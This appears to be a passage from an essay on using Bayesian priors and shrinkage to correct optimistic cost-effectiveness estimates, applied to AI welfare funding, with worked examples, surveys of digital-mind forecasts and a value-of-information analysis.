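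GiveWell is right in theory. If each figure is a posterior mean, choosing the highest causes no disappointment on average, and a wide range around a figure is no reason to rank it lower. But titotal's doubt is justified if the figures aren't posterior means, and GiveWell admits that some aren't. It had been reducing the estimated benefit of nets for insecticide resistance by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, using averages of tests whose results in many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. It had also assumed that rotavirus causes 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in Bihar, India, and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. GiveWell's remedy is to correct these inputs directly.

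The adjustments also contain errors. If GiveWell is too lenient with some programmes and too harsh with others, the ones it treats too leniently are more likely to get funded. So a smaller version of the curse remains, and GiveWell can't easily measure it because it never observes the true effects.

Using several discounts is fine when they have different causes. Worm infections were unusually common during the Kenyan experiment, partly because of El Niño, so GiveWell applies a second reduction to programmes in places with fewer worms. This reduction accounts for how much of the effect to expect elsewhere, after the factor of 0.13 has adjusted the estimate of how large it was in Kenya.

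The opposite mistake is to let one discount excuse every other omission. GiveWell had assumed that the income gains from deworming stay constant as people get older, although the data suggested that they shrink. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay*, one of GiveWell's reasons was that it had already discounted deworming conservatively. But a discount for doubts about whether an effect is real doesn't account for how long the effect lasts. GiveWell later discounted deworming by about another 10% because the gains might shrink.

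### Shrinking the inputs or the total

GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because its staff have better intuitions about the effect of deworming on income than about how much good a dollar of deworming does. It also wants to state its best guess for each input, and it thinks this makes mistakes easier to spot. When a total looks wrong, for example because one programme comes out at 20 times the value of cash and another that seems equally good comes out at 10, GiveWell rechecks the inputs instead of cutting the 20 to 15.

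On a logarithmic scale, the two methods give the same answer if all inputs deserve the same shrinkage weight and their errors are independent. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose an AI welfare figure has only two uncertain inputs:

| | Spread of true values | Error | Weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Welfare per system | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

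The spreads and errors are standard deviations in orders of magnitude. If an estimate is four orders of magnitude above the prior, shrinking the total leaves it two orders above, a factor of 100, wherever the excess comes from. Shrinking the inputs separately leaves a factor of about 1,600 if the whole excess comes from the number of systems, and about 6 if it comes from welfare per system. The two methods agree if each input contributes half the excess. The factor of 100 is the best estimate available to a funder who sees only the total, but a funder who can see the inputs should use them.

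Shrinking inputs separately corrects too little when their errors share a cause. Suppose an estimate multiplies two inputs whose errors and true values all have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If both inputs are estimated at two orders of magnitude above their prior means, halving each gap leaves the product 100 times its prior value. But if an analyst's enthusiasm about AI produced both errors, so that they always move together, the combined gap of four orders of magnitude should shrink to a third of its size, which leaves the product about 20 times its prior value.

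An estimate can also be wrong because the model leaves something out, such as the chance that a developer would have made the same improvement anyway, or that a new generation of systems will replace the ones the project helped. GiveWell points out that neither its own method nor Haber's percentile can account for such omissions, since both work only with what is in the model. A prior for the total could, but only if it were based on the results of comparable projects.

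For AI welfare, GiveWell's reason for working with inputs applies to the number of systems but hardly to welfare per system, since few people have useful intuitions about the latter. A funder could reasonably shrink each input separately, then compare the result with what she would expect of the project as a whole. If the result still looks far too good, she should look for a missing factor or an error shared by several inputs before reducing it again.

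## Which priors can be defended

For the largest AI welfare figures, the funding decision depends more on the funder's prior than on the estimate. An estimate of a million times the benchmark shrank to 130 times under the narrower of the two log-normal priors used earlier, and to 200,000 times under the wider one. Both priors assumed that a typical AI project does as much good as the health programme. If the funder expects a typical AI project to do only a thousandth as much, the same estimate shrinks to about 0.5 times the benchmark under the narrower prior, and she should fund the health programme. Nobody has the data to show which prior is right, but some are easier to defend than others.

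### Four tests for a prior

A prior should rest on information that is independent of the estimate. Suppose the funder reads that a project is a million times as good as the health programme and concludes that AI projects must vary in value by about six orders of magnitude. She has then used the estimate twice, once to widen her prior and again to update it. Basing the prior's spread on other published AI welfare figures has a similar problem, because the spread of those figures includes their errors.

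An evaluator shouldn't choose a prior because it gives the conclusion she wants. An advocate can make the AI project win by widening the prior enough, and a sceptic can narrow it until the project loses. Writing the prior down before reading the proposal makes it harder to adjust the prior to fit a preferred result.

The funder should treat rival causes the same way, though the numbers she uses may differ. If she discounts AI projects because their advocates tend to be enthusiastic, she should ask whether the advocates of health programmes are enthusiastic too.

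Finally, evidence that someone could collect should be able to overturn the prior. Suppose a study has a one in a thousand chance of reporting sentience because of fraud or a mistake, even if the system feels nothing. A positive result can then multiply the odds of sentience by at most a thousand. Someone who starts with a prior of one in a trillion has practically decided the question in advance, because four such studies, with independent flaws, would raise it to about 50% at most.

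### Doubts about sentience, scale and power to help

A funder who is sceptical about AI welfare might doubt that AI systems can feel anything. She might instead doubt the scale, meaning the number of systems and the amount of welfare each could have. Or she might accept both sentience and scale but doubt that anyone can improve these systems' lives. Research on consciousness is relevant to the first doubt, forecasts of computing power to the second, and the record of similar campaigns to the third.

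Doubts about sentience, scale and the power to help affect estimates of AI welfare differently. Lowering the probability of sentience from 10% to 1% divides every estimate by ten. Doubts about scale can lower an estimate of 10^54 by dozens of orders of magnitude. Doubts about whether a project can help can reduce the estimate to zero, or below zero if the project is more likely to do harm than good.

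If the funder merges all her doubts into one low number, she can't tell which discovery should change it, and she may count a doubt twice.

### The record of past charity

Karnofsky's prior comes from people's everyday experience of what their actions achieve and from GiveWell's close study of many charities. The more its staff examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, he wrote, the more unwarranted optimism they tended to find. This experience is evidence about how hard it is to do good, and it predates any AI welfare estimate.

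The main objection, which Karnofsky raises himself, is that nobody knows which past cases to base the prior on. He compares charities with beers on the review site BeerAdvocate, which treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. The average is known, but the site gives no reason for adding ten reviews rather than one or a hundred. For a deworming charity, even the right average is unclear. It could be the average for deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending. An AI welfare project could belong with animal campaigns, basic research or software development, and these probably differ a lot in how much their results vary.

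David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, calculated how much the assumed spread matters. He started from an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for about $100. He assumed that the cost-effectiveness of charities doing such work was log-normal and that this figure came from the top 5% of them, which puts it 1.65 standard deviations above the middle. The first three columns below are his, and the last gives the cost per life implied by the average number of lives saved per dollar.

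| Range covering the middle 95% of charities | Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | Typical cost per life | Cost per life at the average effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 0.25 | $260 | $220 |
| 2 orders | 0.5 | $670 | $340 |
| 3 orders | 0.75 | $1,700 | $390 |
| 4 orders | 1 | $4,500 | $320 |

Barry thought the widest range matched GiveWell's view and the narrowest matched the view of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate. This would explain why Giving What We Can recommended schistosomiasis charities and GiveWell did not. But the typical costs are medians, and the seventeenfold difference between them almost disappears in the last column, which uses averages. A wider spread makes the typical charity worse but adds a few excellent ones, and for the ranges compared here the two effects roughly cancel.

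They stop cancelling when the spread is larger. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the typical cost would rise to $200,000 per life, while the cost at the average effectiveness would fall to about $5. A funder who used Barry's method for AI welfare and assumed such a spread would get an extremely optimistic prior. She would also lack his starting point, because nobody has an estimate for an AI project that they can place in the top 5% of any distribution.

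Karnofsky also uses common sense as a check. When an argument has implications that seem absurd, he suspects that they lie far outside his prior, and he notes that a stronger prior removes many such problems. This comes close to choosing a prior for its conclusion. Relying on common sense is reasonable if it reflects long experience, as it does for strangers who ask for money, but people have much less experience with minds that can be copied a million times.

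The track record of charitable projects gives good grounds for doubt about how much AI welfare projects can help, because they face familiar obstacles such as indifferent companies and plans that go wrong. The record provides little information about the scale of the problem and almost none about whether AI systems are sentient.

### Priors meant to express ignorance

Some people respond to the lack of data by choosing a prior that favours no value over any other, hoping to keep their own opinions out of the calculation. This works when there is plenty of good evidence, because the evidence soon outweighs almost any prior.

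Karnofsky objects to people who say their prior is so weak that they can take rough estimates more or less literally. He thinks they can base a prior on even the few actions whose results they have seen. That prior should be wide, but it can still matter a lot when the estimate is also very rough.

Even a prior of this kind, meant to express ignorance, changes the expected value. If the funder considers every order of magnitude equally likely, and the estimate's error has the usual standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the weight α is 1. The median then equals the estimate, but the expected value is 40,000 times the estimate. If she instead considers every equal interval in ordinary units equally likely, so that a value between 0 and 1 is as likely as one between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, the expected value is about 65 trillion times the estimate. The two expected values differ by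 a factor of more than a billion.

The same problem arises with sentience. If the possible answers are "sentient" and "not sentient", splitting the probability equally gives a 50% chance of sentience. Splitting it equally among "mostly happy", "mostly suffering" and "feels nothing" gives 67%, even though the funder knows no more about the system.

### Penalties for affecting many beings

One reply to Pascal's mugging, known as the leverage penalty, is to treat a threat as less likely in proportion to the number of people it involves. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this. If one person decides what happens to N others, someone who regards herself as a random member of that group of N + 1 should start with a chance of only about 1 in N that she is the one deciding.

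This penalty has the advantage of applying to every cause. A campaigner who believes that she can affect 10^54 future lives is claiming to be in an extremely unusual position, whether those lives are digital or human. The penalty would also reduce Grilo's figure for soil animals, which relies on each dollar removing about five billion animal-years.

However, the penalty can be almost impossible to overcome, even in ordinary cases. Suppose an engineer at an AI company chooses a default setting for 100 million copies of a system. Under the penalty, her prior chance of having this much influence is 1 in 100 million. The company's records confirm the number, and such records are wrong one time in 10,000. This evidence multiplies the odds by about 10,000, which only raises them to 1 to 10,000, so she would have to conclude that the records are almost certainly wrong. Yudkowsky similarly objected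 that someone who uses the penalty would go on disbelieving the stranger even after a spectacular display of magic.

The argument also depends on how people should reason about being one observer among many, which philosophers dispute. Some think a hypothesis deserves more weight if it contains more observers. On that view, a world with N affected beings gets about N times as much weight, which cancels the penalty.

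Analysts can also avoid the penalty by changing what they count. It applies to the number of beings, so a claim about a billion AI systems with human-like welfare would incur a large penalty. A claim about one system with a billion times a human's welfare would incur none, even though it is at least as speculative.

A more moderate version of the penalty would base the prior on how often people have actually had such influence. Many engineers have chosen settings for 100 million copies of a program, so the engineer's prior should be far higher than 1 in 100 million. This version reflects reasonable doubt about the power to help. The penalty is strongest for estimates that include the whole future, because hardly anyone has demonstrably steered what happens thousands of years later.

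### What the history of animals suggests

People who want a higher prior for AI sentience often point to animals. Followers of Descartes thought animals were machines, and many later scientists were reluctant to say that fish feel pain. Opinion has since moved a long way towards recognising animal sentience, and in 2022 British law recognised crabs and octopuses as sentient. If people have repeatedly denied that other beings can feel and then changed their minds, they may be making the same mistake about AI.

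Animal farming also weakens scepticism about very large numbers of affected beings. Farms kill tens of billions of land animals every year, so a prior that assigned almost no probability to an industry affecting that many sentient beings would have been wrong.

Sceptics can answer that a chicken shares its ancestry, much of its nervous system and the chemistry of pain with humans, while a chatbot mainly shares their language, which it learned by imitating them. People have also mistakenly attributed minds to things. In the 1960s, some users attributed understanding and feelings to ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple scripts to turn their statements into questions. Advocates choose their examples mostly from cases in which the sceptics were wrong, but a fair history would also include ELIZA, dolls, rivers and everything else that people have believed to have a mind.

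Suppose, with invented numbers, that past doubts about whether groups of animals were sentient proved wrong 80% of the time. The funder thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems belong with these cases, and if they don't, she gives them a 1% chance of being sentient. Her prior is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 17%. Almost all of this depends on her 20% guess that the comparison holds, so she needs a reason for that guess other than the history of doubts about animals.

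Farming supports the sceptics' doubts about how much we can help. The number of farmed animals has kept growing even as more people have accepted that these animals can suffer. Proving that AI systems are sentient would not guarantee them better treatment either.

### Expert forecasts

The funder could also base its prior on the judgement of people who have studied the subject. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 experts on AI research and policy; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; 7 professional forecasters; and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to count only those with at least roughly as much capacity for welfare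 as a typical human.

The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one would exist by 2025 was only 4.5%, but it rose to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040. For 2050 it was 50%, and for 2100 it was 65%.

For the questions about scale, survey participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median answers suggested that within five years of its creation, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Most participants doubted that systems with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much of the total in the first ten years. An estimate is therefore harder to defend if it relies on a few such systems rather than on large numbers of digital minds. Participants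 disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall.

The main objection is self-selection. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The median for 2040 was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among AI experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

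Even moderate self-selection can bias a survey average. Suppose half of all experts would say 50% and the other half 10%, so that the true average is 30%. If the first half are three times as likely to take part, the survey average is 40%. The participants seem to have expected more scepticism. The AI experts guessed on average that their group's median for 2040 would be 32%, but it was 50%. Caviola and Saad mention self-selection and social pressure to keep such opinions quiet as possible explanations.

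In a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. This is some evidence that self-selection didn't produce the whole result. But the median respondent from the American public gave the same estimate, so the researchers may not have been using any special knowledge.

The forecasts aren't fully independent of AI welfare estimates either, because experts and analysts read the same papers. One participant took their lower bound for 2030, 0.1%, from a published article whose authors had chosen that figure to be generous to sceptics. An analyst who uses the survey as a separate source is partly repeating that article.

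Finally, the survey's 20% is the chance that a digital mind exists anywhere by 2030, so if the funder's project helps only one kind of system, such as a particular chatbot, her probability that it is sentient should usually be lower. But the survey excluded minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human, so the chance that some computer system feels something is higher than the survey figure.

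### Models that combine theories of consciousness

Rethink Priorities has tried to make such judgements more systematic. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 "stances" on consciousness. One is global workspace theory, which associates consciousness with a central store that makes selected information available to many specialised processes. Another is based on similarities with living organisms, and a third on whether interacting with the system feels like interacting with a person.

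The model starts with 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each indicator. The model uses these estimates to update the probabilities of 20 more general features, such as attention or intelligence, and then uses the features to update the probability of consciousness. It does this separately for each stance and combines the results.

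Every system started with a prior of one in six. The likelihood ratio in the table is the probability of the evidence if the system is conscious, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

| System | Median probability of consciousness | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28 |
| Chickens | 49% | 4.6 |
| Large language models of 2024 | 8% | 0.43 |
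| ELIZA | 0.6% | 0.05 |

The evidence counted against consciousness in the 2024 large language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, but much less than it did for ELIZA. The stance based on cognitive complexity gave these models a 57% probability of being conscious, while the one based on biological similarity gave them 2%.

Shiller and colleagues warn against using the 8% from this table as p, because it depends heavily on the prior, and they don't claim that their prior of one in six is correct. They chose it partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. With a likelihood ratio of 0.43, a prior of 1% becomes 0.4%, a prior of 10% becomes 5%, and a prior of 50% becomes 30%. The funder therefore still needs her own prior, but she can use the model to see roughly how strong the evidence is and whether it should raise or lower that prior.

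The 8% is also a median, but an expected value needs a mean. Four of the 13 stances raised the probability above one in six, one of them to 57%. Even if the other nine had all given 2%, the lowest result for any stance, the average across the 13 would be almost 10%.

The ratio of 0.43 changes with the prior, because the model averages probabilities across stances. When the prior is very low, the few stances that favour consciousness dominate the average. The cognitive complexity stance alone multiplies the odds by about 6.6. If each stance's ratio stays roughly constant, the average for a very low prior is at least 0.8 times the prior, which is hardly any evidence against consciousness. A funder who starts at one in a million should therefore not halve her probability because of this model.

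The result for humans is a useful check on extreme scepticism. Someone who started with a prior of 0.1% for every system and used the same indicators would put the probability that humans are conscious at only a few percent. People know from their own experience that humans are conscious, but the model deliberately excludes this evidence. So either the indicators are too weak or the prior is too low, and in both cases a low result for an AI system provides little evidence about whether it is conscious.

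The model relies on little data. Sixteen experts answered questions about the language models, but only six of them answered about every indicator, and 13 experts rated the plausibility of the stances. The model also treats indicators as independent given the feature they belong to, so it can count related abilities more than once. Finally, it estimates consciousness, but AI welfare depends on sentience, and a system might have visual experiences without feeling pleasure or pain.

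More recent evidence could change the result. In August 2026, *The Economist* used the model with updated data and a new calibration for an article that also appeared in Mint as *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*. In an experiment the article describes, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. Words such as "half way" and "done" appeared in its internal layers but not in its answer. The researchers compared the part of the network that held these words to a global workspace. If the 13 stances have equal weight, certainty under global workspace theory would raise the average by at most about 8 percentage points, unless other stances also count the finding as evidence.

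Experts still disagree about what such findings mean. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AI systems are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think consciousness is unlikely in current neural networks because of their architecture, but they don't rule it out for artificial systems in general. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, doubts both the claim that AI is obviously not conscious and the claim that it probably already is. All three views are compatible with a probability of 5%, so they narrow the range of defensible priors less than they seem to.

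### Bias against unfamiliar minds

The only minds that people know well are biological, so a prior based on known minds puts AI systems at a disadvantage. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey considered it parochial to think that only non-digital materials can support experience. One warned that people may keep making their criteria harder to meet. Before large language models, many expected digital minds to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks). Now most expect the opposite, and the participant wasn't sure that the evidence justified this change.

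Defenders of a low prior reply that differences from known conscious beings are evidence. If every confirmed case of consciousness has neurons, a system without them should start with a lower probability of being conscious than a newly discovered mammal. This isn't a moral judgement about the system, because a funder can think it unlikely to suffer and still give any suffering it has the same weight as equal human suffering.

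Both sides have a point, but part of the dispute can be resolved by not counting the same evidence twice. Shiller and colleagues gave every system the same prior to keep out assumptions about which ones are conscious. In one illustration, they instead used 10% for ELIZA and the language models and 90% for chickens and humans. A sceptic who chose such priors because animals are biological would have to take biology out of the model's indicators, or it would be counted twice.

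Familiarity can also raise a prior too much. A virtual friend that talks about its feelings seems more like a person than a delivery-planning program does, although both may run on similar networks. A funder who relies on her intuition may therefore set her prior too high for the virtual friend and too low for the planning program.

### Whether invented priors hide ignorance

Christian Smith, who had been in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, rejected most of these approaches in 2019, in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He agreed that the optimizer's curse is a serious problem, and thought the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. But he argued that these data don't exist for most causes effective altruists consider, so people invent a prior.

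He called this a wrong-way reduction, the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has. Here, the simple method is Bayes' rule and the missing part is a well-founded prior. In his view, being ignorant is not the same as having a probability distribution.

One of his examples is the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a complete brain on a computer, in his lifetime. If he forces himself to estimate it, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. An AI welfare calculation would contain only the last number, so its readers wouldn't see that he had considered values a hundred times apart.

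Christian Smith also criticised Karnofsky's reliance on intuition. He argued that someone who can describe a prior can calculate with it, even if the prior is hard to justify. If Karnofsky can't do the calculation, then in Smith's view he is using careful judgement, and calling this a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound like a general mathematical method.

One commenter on the essay replied that every way of thinking rests on assumptions that nobody can prove. A prior that is hard to defend is usually hard to attack as well, and refusing to state it doesn't remove it from the decision. He added that without probabilities, nobody would have discovered the optimizer's curse or know how to correct it. He also denied that Bayesian reasoning treats a vague guess like the odds of a coin toss. People should change a vague guess much more readily when new evidence arrives, and they can show this by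 saying how far a week of research would be likely to move it. Christian Smith answered that people can rarely measure this reliably for the questions he had in mind.

They also disagreed about investors. Christian Smith pointed out that successful venture capitalists make very uncertain bets and seldom use Bayesian calculations. The commenter, who had worked for a small venture capital firm, said its staff used numerical estimates all the time, and that these were cruder than the ones effective altruists use. Neither observation shows what works for AI welfare, because investors eventually learn which companies made money.

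Another commenter used coins to show how a badly chosen prior can bring back the optimizer's curse. Suppose someone flips each of a thousand fair coins ten times, and her prior treats every possible bias as equally likely. There is a 62% chance that at least one coin lands heads every time. If one does, she will estimate that it has a 92% chance of heads on the next flip, although the true chance is 50%. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but with enough coins, her prior leads her to overestimate the luckiest coin's chance of heads.

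The same commenter suggested preferring options that look good under most reasonable priors. His opponent recommended combining the priors into one and maximising the expected value. For AI welfare, the widest prior largely determines the result under the second rule. If the funder gives equal weight to the results of 130 and 200,000, the average is about 100,000, and the narrower prior's result adds almost nothing to it. The wider prior also made the million-fold estimate less surprising, so she should give it more weight, which raises the average to about 150,000.

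Some researchers do something similar with theories of consciousness. McClelland, an agnostic, argues for caution about what current methods can show about artificial consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) formally represents this agnosticism as spreading one's confidence over several kinds of theory. Christian Smith would probably object that an agnostic has no such distribution.

His objection is convincing as a warning about precision, but it doesn't show that the funder can do without a prior, because funding the AI project and turning it down both imply some view of its worth. She can state her prior as a range and say which parts of it come from evidence. If she would make the same decision throughout the range, she doesn't need to settle on one value. Otherwise, she should say that she is relying on her judgement and give the value at which her decision would change.

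## One AI welfare figure discounted from start to finish

A funder has to work through the whole correction for a specific proposal to find the point at which her decision would change. All figures in this example are invented. A charity wants to persuade AI companies to train their chatbots in ways that would cause less distress if the chatbots are sentient. Its analyst estimates that if they are sentient, a dollar spent on this campaign does 10,000 times as much good as a dollar given to the well-measured health programme. His estimate has an error of two orders of magnitude, and he puts the probability of sentience at 5%. Multiplying 10,000 by 5% gives 500, so the charity advertises its campaign as 500 times as good as the health programme.

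### From 500 to about a half

The funder starts with the 10,000 figure, which is conditional on sentience. Her prior for such projects is centred on the health programme, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The shrinkage weight α is therefore 1 / (1 + 2²/1²), or 0.2. This shrinks the estimate from four orders of magnitude above the benchmark to 0.8, so the median is about 6 times the benchmark. The mean is higher, at about 53 times the benchmark, because of a small chance of a huge effect.

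She then multiplies the mean by the 5% probability of sentience, which gives 2.6. She doesn't shrink the 5%, because the analyst reached it after comparing several theories of consciousness and allowing for his doubts about each. He also says he would bet at those odds. Shrinking it towards her own prior would count his doubts twice.

At 2.6 times the benchmark, the campaign is still better than the health programme. But it might backfire, for example if companies respond by training their chatbots to hide distress. The funder thinks the campaign has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equally large harm. Subtracting 40% from 60% leaves 20%, and 20% of 2.6 is about 0.5 times the benchmark, so the health programme is now almost twice as good as the campaign.

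Two easy mistakes would have changed this result. Shrinking the advertised 500 instead of the 10,000 would have put the campaign at almost 6 times the benchmark. The other mistake is treating a mean as a median. If the 10,000 was the mean of the analyst's distribution, the correct result is about 0.06.

A rough discount would probably have been too small. In his 2011 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky criticised people who notice that their estimates look too optimistic and multiply them by an arbitrary 1%, 10% or 20%, because nobody can tell whether such a number fits the weakness of the estimate, the strength of the prior and the distance between them. Here, even multiplying by 1% would leave the campaign at 5 times the benchmark. The size of the discount depends heavily on the distance between the estimate and the prior. Shrinkage divided the estimate of 10,000 by 190, but with the same prior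 and error it would divide an estimate of 100 by only about 5.

### What would change the decision

The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the campaign and the health programme to be equally good.

| Input | Value used | Value at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|
| Prior spread, orders of magnitude | 1 | 1.1 |
| Value of a typical project if the systems are sentient | 1 × benchmark | 2.2 × benchmark |
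| Chance that the campaign helps | 60% | 69% |
| Probability of sentience | 5% | 9.5% |
| Error of the estimate, orders of magnitude | 2 | 1.5 |
| Analyst's estimate | 10,000 | 250,000 |

The analyst's estimate would have to be 25 times higher to change the decision, but a slightly wider prior would also change it. GiveWell said in 2023 that it planned to make these sensitivity checks a more routine part of its research, for individual inputs as well as final results. They are even more useful for AI welfare, because they show a funder which disagreements she can ignore. For example, she and the analyst don't need to settle whether the right estimate is 5,000 or 50,000, because she would fund the health programme either way.

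The prior spread has the largest effect:

| Prior spread | α | Median | Mean | After the 5% | After allowing for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 53 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 28 | 1,250 | 63 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The result changes by a factor of about 400 between spreads of 0.5 and 1.5. With a spread of 2, the corrected mean is twice the analyst's estimate, because the prior mean alone is 40,000.

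The analyst's work affects the funder's choice only if the spread of her prior is between 1.1 and 1.3. If the spread is above 1.3, she should prefer an average campaign of this kind to the health programme before she reads any estimate. If it is below 1.1, she should prefer the health programme even after reading the analyst's estimate.

Averaging over several spreads doesn't help, because the widest one has a disproportionate effect on the average. If she gives a 96% probability to a spread of 1 and 4% to a spread of 1.5 after reading the proposal, the options tie. If she gives 10% to the wider spread, the campaign is worth 1.7 times the benchmark.

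### Evidence about the spread

A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, a forum post about the same kind of correction, argues that large discounts are rarely justified if project quality has a heavy tail. This holds when errors have a fixed size, as with titotal's heavy-tailed charities, but errors in AI welfare figures grow with the estimate. With an error of two orders of magnitude, α reaches 0.8 only if the prior spread is four orders of magnitude. That prior would make the average campaign more than 10^18 times as good as the health programme if the systems are sentient, which hardly anyone believes.

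David Barry considered spreads from 0.25 to 1 for schistosomiasis charities, all below the 1.1 at which the funder's decision changes. But these charities all treat the same disease, and AI welfare projects could differ much more. One might change the settings of a single small chatbot, while another might change the industry's standard training method.

An evaluator could measure some of this variation by recording how many AI systems past campaigns reached per dollar, using the companies' own usage figures. If reach had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and everything else about the projects varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the total standard deviation would be √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, which is just enough for the campaign to win. If reach also had a standard deviation of 0.5, the total would be 0.7 and the health programme would win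 easily.

The funder could also ask two teams that share as few assumptions as possible to estimate the value of the same proposals. If the teams' errors are independent, their estimates will tend to rise and fall together only because the proposals' true values differ. The covariance between the two sets of estimates, which measures this tendency, then equals the variance of the true values.

This test needs many proposals. If errors are two orders of magnitude and the true spread is 1, a variance estimate from thirty proposals would typically be off by about 0.9, when the true variance is 1. A hundred proposals could probably distinguish a spread of 0.5 from one of 1.5, but distinguishing 1 from 1.1 would take more than two thousand. Errors that both teams share but that vary from project to project would also make the spread look too large. The spread of 1 in this example is therefore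 partly a judgement, and no realistic study would make it precise enough to settle a close decision.

### What research is worth when the project loses

Suppose the funder keeps her spread of 1 and the campaign stays at about half the value of the health programme. She may do better by first paying for research that could change her mind than by donating to the health programme straight away.

On average, research does not make the campaign look any better. If the funder learned for certain whether the chatbots are sentient, there is a 5% chance that the campaign's value would rise to 10.5 times the benchmark and a 95% chance that it would fall to zero. The average is still about 0.5. The benefit comes from her choice afterwards, because she would fund the campaign in the first case and the health programme in the second:

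5% × 10.5 + 95% × 1 ≈ 1.48

The research would raise the good done by each dollar she has left from 1 unit, the value of the health programme, to 1.48. She could therefore spend up to 32% of her budget on a definite answer and do at least as much good with the rest as she would have done without the research.

Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao used the same method to calculate how much GiveWell should be willing to spend on research into five of the charities it had evaluated. They put a probability distribution on each charity's cost-effectiveness and then simulated what GiveWell would fund if it knew the true values. Removing all the uncertainty would be worth at most about 11% of the budget. Nearly all of that value came from research on New Incentives, a vaccination charity whose cost-effectiveness had a wide range of possible values and an average close to the top charity's. Research on GiveDirectly,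 which gives people cash, was worth nothing because no plausible result would make it the best option.

Real studies leave some doubt, so Nolan and colleagues suggest spending only about a tenth of the maximum. A funder who can describe the study in advance can calculate its value directly. Suppose a test for sentience gives a positive result for 80% of sentient systems and 10% of non-sentient ones. A positive result would raise the probability of sentience from 5% to 30% and the campaign's value to 3.1, so the test is worth up to 22% of her budget. A weaker test that gives a positive result for 60% of sentient systems and 40% of the others is worth nothing, because even a positive result would raise the probability only to 7%, below the 9.5% she needs to change her decision.

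| What the funder learns | Good per remaining dollar | Most she should pay, share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – |
| Whether the campaign helps or harms | 1.98 | 49% |
| Whether the systems are sentient | 1.48 | 32% |
| The exact size of the effect if they are | 1.31 | 24% |
| The result of the 80%/10% sentience test | 1.29 | 22% |
| A better estimate of the size, with half the error | 1.16 | 14% |

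Learning whether the campaign helps or harms is worth more than learning whether the systems are sentient. Some of the research on the campaign's effects is also easier. Polls can show whether early campaigning turns the public against AI welfare, and a small pilot can show whether companies change their training. It is much harder to find out whether the new training reduces distress or only the signs of it.

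Better estimates are worth more when there are many options to choose from. With thirty charities in titotal's model, cutting the error from 200 lives to 50 was worth up to 53% of the budget. In this example, halving the error in the size of the effect is worth only 14%. This is because it informs only one choice between two options, and there is only about a 9% chance that the true effect is large enough for the campaign to be the better option.

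The prior also affects the value of research. With a spread of 0.5, the campaign would lose even if the chatbots were certainly sentient, so research on sentience alone is worth nothing. With a spread of 1.5, the campaign already wins, and a definite answer about sentience is worth only about 7% of the budget. An answer is most valuable when the decision is close. Errors in the spread therefore affect research budgets too. Nolan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust their charity estimates towards a prior. Doing so could change their estimates of the value of research.

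A funder who took the advertised 500 literally would have almost no reason to investigate, because she would already plan to fund the campaign and a definite answer about sentience would be worth only 0.2% of her budget. Karnofsky complained about this in the GiveWell post, using the example of people trying to control the weather. If they believe their attempts have enormous expected value, they can't justify a costly study of whether the attempts work, even though that is when they most need one.

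### When less evidence is an advantage

In *The Moral Value of Information*, Askell (2017) argues that if two options have the same expected value, a funder should usually prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because there is more to learn from it. She compares an untested coin with one that has landed heads about half the time in a million flips. The chance of heads on the next flip is 50% for both, but five heads in a row would change one's opinion of the untested coin much more.

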